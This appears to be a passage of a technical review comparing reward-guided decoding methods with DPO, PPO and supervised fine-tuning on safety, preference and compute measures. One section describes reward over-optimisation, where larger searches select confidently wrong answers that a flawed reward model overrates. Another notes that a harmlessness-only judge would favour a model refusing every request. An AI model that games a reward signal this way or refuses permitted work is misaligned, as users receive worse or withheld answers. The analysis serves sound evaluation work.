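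The most useful comparison for chat models comes from *DSCD* (2025), which tested a decoding method called self-constrained decoding on a Llama 2 7B chat model without safety training. GPT-4o judged the safety of its answers in five tests from a dataset called SafeEdit:

| Method | Average safety score | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42.9% | 7.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.8% | 4.29 |
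| DPO | 60.0% | 6.99 |
| Self-constrained decoding | 62.4% | 6.87 |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus decoding | 75.0% | 5.04 |
| DPO plus decoding | 61.2% | 6.90 |

Supervised fine-tuning was the safest single method and by far the least fluent. DPO and guided decoding were about level on both safety and fluency. Their individual scores move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 cases per test. The 2.4-point difference between them would then be six answers out of 250. Combining the methods added almost nothing to safety on this model. On a second model, where DPO alone reached only 48.8%, adding guided decoding raised the score to as much as 58.4%.

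## Human preferences: guided decoding compared with RLHF and DPO

In the toxicity tests, part of fine-tuning's lead may have come from training on the same classifiers that graded the results. RLHF, DPO and reward-guided decoding don't have that advantage with human preferences, because no classifier defines those preferences and all three methods have to infer them from a limited set of comparisons.

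The argument that guidance can match fine-tuning rests on four claims. Both approaches aim at the same target distribution, the base model reweighted by reward. An exact rule for choosing each token samples from this target without changing the base model's weights. A guide can learn good enough estimates of the values the rule needs, and running the guide takes little enough compute to be worthwhile. Mathematics can settle the first two claims, but the last two need experiments.

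### A shared target that no method quite reaches

Kanai and colleagues note that best-of-N also optimises the KL-penalised objective of PPO and DPO as the number of responses grows. With perfect training or unlimited samples, all three would reach similar results.

In practice, fine-tuning also falls short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* reports that best-of-N achieved a higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, although PPO trains on this trade-off directly and best-of-N doesn't train the base model. Guidance can therefore compete with fine-tuning without being exact, as long as it falls short by no more than fine-tuning does.

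Controlled Decoding and GenARM only approximate the exact token-by-token rule. The Controlled Decoding paper acknowledges that its token-level objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective of RLHF and DPO. It still measures every method by whole-response reward and KL, which favours the models trained with RLHF and DPO.

### Predicting a preference from the first few words

The weakest premise is that a guide can learn the values well enough. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* reports how often its value functions scored the response that people preferred above the other one, using pairs of complete responses from HH-RLHF. On held-out pairs, the two value functions were right 62.9% and 63.1% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the ordinary reward model. Since guessing gives 50%, their advantage over chance was about 60% of the reward model's. Complete responses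 are also the easiest case, because nothing is left to predict.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the score of an unfinished response predicts its final score. The test used 50 HH-RLHF prompts, a 0.3-billion-parameter reward model and responses of four 32-token blocks. After the first block, the correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51, so the partial score explained about a quarter of the variation in the final one. After the third block, the correlation was 0.97, but by then three quarters of the response was fixed.

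The early choices may also be the most important. The scores of competing candidates varied most in the first block, and their variance fell by nearly 46% in the second block and by more than 75% by the fourth. Noisier early scores could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that early tokens matter most. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) also supports the idea. Sampling only the first tokens from a DPO model and the rest from the model it was tuned from gave a better balance of reward and KL divergence than the paper's baseline. If early tokens do matter most, a guide has to choose them when it has the least evidence to go on.

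Training a good value function can also take a lot of data. RE-Control, the gradient-based method that Kanai and colleagues compared with their own, trained its value function on 349,000 prompts.

### Controlled Decoding beside PPO and DPO

A method that departs further from the base model can usually get more reward, so a comparison at a single setting can make either approach look good. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* therefore compares whole curves of reward, or of win rate over the base model, against KL divergence. The main base model was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023. The team varied the guidance weight for token-level guidance, the regularisation strength for PPO, DPO and IPO (a relative of DPO), and the number of candidates for best-of-K and blockwise guidance. DPO and IPO trained on pairs of fresh responses from the model being tuned, so outdated training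 data did not put them at a disadvantage.

The first test rewarded longer replies because length can be measured exactly, which rules out errors in the reward. Token-level guidance gave a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than DPO and IPO. Using the CD-Q value function to choose among blocks of tokens did better still. With six candidates per block, it reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-K with 50 complete responses.

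A formula in the paper makes this result easier to understand. Choosing the best of $K$ samples moves the output from the base model by at most

$$\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

nats. For 50 complete responses the limit is 2.9 nats. For six candidates it is 0.96 nats per block, so a response of three blocks also has a limit of 2.9. Guidance by blocks reaches the same distance from the base model with about an eighth of the generated text.

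The results were less favourable for human preference. The team trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to train every method, and had the larger PaLM 2-L judge which replies were more helpful and harmless. Token-level guidance improved little on the baselines. Blockwise guidance did far better than PPO and IPO but worse than best-of-K. It also beat IPO and lost to best-of-K on summaries of Reddit posts. Length is much easier to predict from an unfinished reply than human approval, which probably explains why token-level guidance worked for length but not for preference. Larger blocks, which give the value function more text to judge, also gave better results, up to the longest tested, 32 tokens.

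Guidance and training worked well together. Guidance by blocks with eight candidates on a DPO model gave about the same win rate and KL divergence as with 32 candidates on the untuned model, although the value function had not been trained on text from the DPO model. Half of the total KL divergence, about 5 nats, came from DPO and half from guidance. But with four candidates each, DPO with guidance by blocks only matched DPO followed by best-of-4, which needs no value function.

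### GenARM against DPO

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, compared guidance and DPO under closely matched conditions. They started from the LLaMA 7B model that Khanov and colleagues had fine-tuned on preferred HH-RLHF responses. They then trained both a DPO model and a GenARM guide from it, using the same comparisons for one epoch and updating only a small set of added weights. GPT-4 judged replies of up to 128 tokens to 300 prompts:

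| Method compared with DPO | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

Transfer-Q extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 tokens before scoring the candidates, while CARDS generates and rejects short segments. Both methods and ARGS lost to DPO. All three use a reward model trained on complete responses to score incomplete ones.

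GenARM's 2.9-point lead over DPO is too small to count as a win, because with 300 prompts the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points. DPO could be several points better. The paper reports error margins of a few tenths of a point, which are too small to include the variation between prompts. The comparison also used only one setting for each method, so it doesn't show which performs better at a given KL divergence.

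A second experiment tested whether a small guide can replace the tuning of a large model. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter guide on UltraFeedback and applied it to the supervised 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, a 2023 model family. They compared the guided models with the DPO versions released by Tulu 2's developers. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of open-ended answers, GenARM beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it achieved more than 70% of DPO's improvement, with and without a correction for answer length.

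DPO still won at the largest size, where avoiding training would save the most. A 7-billion-parameter guide can contribute only the preferences it could learn, much as proxy-tuning transfers only what small-scale tuning produces. For a developer who can't afford to train a 70-billion-parameter model, getting most of the gain may still be enough. GenARM also beat best-of-16 at every size while generating only one response. ARGS often produced gibberish as its answers got longer.

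### Adaptive Blockwise Search against DPO and supervised fine-tuning

Quamar and colleagues' method, AdaSearch, generates several candidates for each block, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, and continues from there. It uses most of its computation on the start of the response. A typical schedule is 64 candidates for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8 for the next three. With 32-token blocks, this generates 3,840 tokens for a 128-token response, the same as best-of-30.

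The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each method's response to one from the starting model. Each test used 300 prompts.

| Task and starting model | Fine-tuned | AdaSearch |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3.1 8B, against DPO | 72.3% | 78.7% |
| HH-RLHF, Mistral 7B, against DPO | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Positive film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B, against supervised fine-tuning | 62.3% | 89.7% |
| Positive film reviews, Mistral 7B, against supervised fine-tuning | 59.7% | 93.0% |
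| Positive film reviews, Pythia 6.9B, against supervised fine-tuning | 63.0% | 91.0% |
| Positive film reviews, Qwen 2.5 7B, against supervised fine-tuning | 52.3% | 84.0% |

The DPO baseline was weak because training used only a quarter of the data and updated a small set of added weights. The fine-tuned models also generated one response per prompt, while AdaSearch generated 30 times as much text as it returned. A fairer test would sample 30 responses from the DPO model and keep the best.

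The judge, GPT-4.1, was instructed to choose between responses solely on harmlessness, although HH-RLHF comparisons also cover helpfulness. A model that refused every request could therefore do well on this test.

The methods' different goals explain the film-review results more simply than the superiority of search does. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate ordinary positive reviews, which often include some criticism. AdaSearch instead looked for the text that a sentiment classifier would rate most positive, which matched the test because the judge picked the more positive review.

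The paper also reports different values for some of the same results. The main results give AdaSearch 76.8% instead of 78.7% for what appears to be the same Llama model on HH-RLHF, and 84.1% instead of 93.0% for Mistral on film reviews. With the lower figures, AdaSearch would still lead supervised fine-tuning, but its already uncertain lead over DPO would narrow.

In another experiment, Quamar and colleagues compared small models with a stronger model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama, on HH-RLHF prompts. The small models included the supervised and DPO versions of Tulu 3, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. With one response each, the supervised version won 64.6% of comparisons and the DPO version won 70.9%. With AdaSearch, they won 84.3% and 84.8%. Search therefore raised the win rate more than DPO did, and almost eliminated the difference between the two versions. The judge again considered only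 harmlessness, so these results are weak evidence of how helpful the small models are.

Best-of-30 beat the supervised model's single responses in 69.3% of direct comparisons, yet it lowered the model's win rate against the large Llama from 64.6% to 57.1%. Noise or an inconsistent judge could explain this discrepancy, and either possibility is a reason to distrust differences of a few points.

### When the reward rises and the text gets worse

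Reward models make mistakes, and a larger search is more likely to select a response that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose one response in 50 gives a wrong answer but explains it so confidently that the reward model scores it above every correct response. Best-of-2 returns such a response 4% of the time and best-of-48 returns one 62% of the time, so the answers get worse even as the average reward rises.

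Lin and Zhang tested best-of-N on MMLU-Pro, using Llama 3.1 8B and a reward model of the same size. As they increased the number of responses from 2 to 48, the average reward kept rising, but accuracy rose at first and then fell. The accuracy of GGRO, their gradient-guided method, kept improving as they raised the number of revisions per segment from one to eight. They attribute this to GGRO's narrower search, which is less likely to reach the extreme scores where the reward model's errors dominate. GGRO's reward also levelled off sooner, so the test doesn't show what would happen if GGRO reached the same reward as best-of-48.

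Guided decoding may work less well with a weaker reward model. With the 8-billion-parameter pair, ARGS raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 44.1% to 51.4%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a weaker reward model, ARGS lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%, and SEA, which adjusts the logits of a whole response, lowered it to 30.7%.

The results for alignment-aware decoding, which picks tokens by how much DPO raised their probability, show how far a reward model and another judge can disagree. Berdoz and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding of the same DPO models. For models tuned on each of two preference datasets, they used the same set of prompts and two judges: a public reward model trained on the same dataset, and GPT-4. The table gives the share of comparisons that alignment-aware decoding won:

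| Model | Nectar, reward model | Nectar, GPT-4 | Skywork, reward model | Skywork, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 98% | 76% | 72% | 76% |
| Llama 8B | 99% | 76% | 78% | 77% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 84% | 44% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85% | 54% | 74% | 75% |

On Skywork, the reward model's scores and GPT-4's ratings roughly matched. On Nectar, the reward model's scores greatly overstated the improvement, and for the smallest model they showed a large win where GPT-4's ratings showed a loss. The preference data or the reward model trained on it therefore seems to matter as much as the decoding method. GPT-4's ratings can also be wrong. In Berdoz and colleagues' human study of the 3-billion-parameter Llama tuned on Skywork, people preferred the method to greedy decoding by a much narrower margin than in GPT-4's ratings.

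Measures of the text itself changed less. Quamar and colleagues tested AdaSearch on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the harmlessness test, the reward rose from 0.18 to 0.23, while Dist-2 fell from 0.74 to 0.70 and coherence, measured by the similarity of neighbouring sentences, fell from 0.35 to 0.32. Dist-2 also fell slightly in the sentiment and mathematics tests. Coherence rose slightly for sentiment but fell from 0.53 to 0.40 for mathematics. Perplexity improved in all three tests, but more repetitive text would also improve it.

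Reward models can also favour longer replies. When Controlled Decoding guided replies toward helpfulness and harmlessness, they got longer. A length penalty during decoding kept them at their original length, but the guided replies then won fewer comparisons, so some of the apparent gain in quality came with the extra length.

In principle, fine-tuning should have the same problem. If a reward model overrates a response, the target distribution gives that response too much probability, and any method that samples from the target will reproduce the error, whether or not it changes the weights. The Controlled Decoding paper limits its curves to KL divergences below 10 nats because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that point. Within this range, PaLM 2-L preferred text guided block by block to text from PPO and IPO at the same KL divergence. This result gives no sign that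 fine-tuning is safer at a given distance from the base model, but it doesn't show the point at which further increases in reward stop improving each method's text.

KL divergence is also a poor warning sign. Under the best-of-K formula, choosing among 48 responses moves the output at most 2.9 nats from the base model, well below 10, yet Lin and Zhang's best-of-48 was already past its peak accuracy. A developer has to check the text with a judge that wasn't used for guidance, even when the output stays close to the base model.

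### When training becomes cheaper

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once, while guidance adds compute for every token generated. The following comparison is illustrative, not measured, and uses the common approximation that running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token and that training takes another four for the backward pass.

Suppose a developer applies DPO to an 8-billion-parameter model with 60 million response tokens, or about 60,000 pairs of 500-token responses. DPO trains one copy of the model and runs a second, frozen copy for comparison, so each token takes eight operations per parameter:

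$$8 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (6 \times 10^7) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{18}$$

An 8-billion-parameter guide adds two operations per parameter, or $1.6 \times 10^{10}$, for every generated token. If the guide is available ready-made, the two costs are equal after

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{18}}{1.6 \times 10^{10}} \approx 240 \text{ million tokens}$$

At 300 tokens per reply, that is 800,000 replies. A service that writes 10,000 replies a day would reach it in 80 days, and after that fine-tuning is cheaper. The answer changes a great deal with the setup:

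| Setup | Training avoided (operations) | Added per token (operations) | Fine-tuning is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, ready-made 8B guide | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 240 million tokens |
| 8B model, 8B guide trained on the same data | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 60 million tokens |
| 70B model, 8B guide trained on the same data | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 billion tokens |
| 8B model, AdaSearch with a ready-made scorer | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 × 10¹¹ | 8 million tokens |

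The second and third rows assume a guide like GenARM's, which needs no frozen copy during training. The last row leaves out the small amount of compute used for scoring. AdaSearch generates 30 tokens for each one it returns, so fine-tuning takes less total compute after only about 65,000 responses of 128 tokens.

The arithmetic leaves out two factors with opposite effects. Developers often train several models to find a good KL penalty, and five training runs would raise the first result from 240 million tokens to 1.2 billion. But graphics cards usually perform operations more efficiently in training, where they process many tokens at once, than in generating text token by token, so measured in money, fine-tuning would probably become cheaper sooner than the table shows.

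### Memory, waiting time and changing goals

A guide also needs memory. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, and a guide of the same size doubles that. The same guide adds only 11% to the 140 gigabytes that a 70-billion-parameter model takes. Each model also has to store its own cached keys and values for the text so far.

The waiting time depends heavily on the method. With a 7-billion-parameter base model and a reward model of the same size on one graphics card, GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, ARGS took 7.7, CARDS took 87 and Transfer-Q took 131. With best-of-N, users see nothing until every response is complete, while a program that chooses among blocks can display the first block as soon as it has picked one.

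Guidance has its clearest advantage when goals change. Xu and colleagues trained one guide for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, starting from Alpaca 7B, a 2023 chat model. They then combined the two guides, giving each a weight that a user or operator could change for each request. When someone asked how to post tweets that seemed to come from the president, a DPO model trained only for helpfulness explained how to do it, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. GenARM, with both guides weighted equally, advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

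In GPT-4 evaluations across a range of weights, GenARM balanced the two goals about as well as reinforcement learning, which has to train a new model for each balance. GenARM also did better than rewarded soups, an alternative that needs less compute because it trains one model per goal and averages their parameters. Users can also set GenARM's weight on harmlessness to zero, a setting Xu and colleagues tested, so an operator would have to restrict the controls to prevent this.

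Suppose users want 100 different balances. By the same arithmetic as before, training 100 DPO models takes $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, while two ready-made 8-billion-parameter guides add $3.2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token. The guides would use more computation than the training only after 12 billion tokens across all users. But each additional goal requires running another guide. PARM, which *UniARM* (2026) describes and builds on, reduces this added computation by putting the adjustable preferences in a single guide.

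Guidance can also save work when the base model changes. Controlled Decoding applied a value function trained for one PaLM 2 model to two others without retraining it, and it still performed about as well as best-of-K. With PPO or DPO, each new model would have needed its own training run.

For a fixed goal, a developer can use guidance to produce training data, then train the model on that data so it no longer needs guidance when generating text. Berdoz and colleagues did this with a DPO model trained on a tenth of the available comparisons. They paired preferred responses from alignment-aware decoding with ordinary samples from the same model, and ran DPO again on these pairs. Repeating this nearly closed the gap in reward between their model and one trained on all the data, and the resulting model generated text at normal speed.
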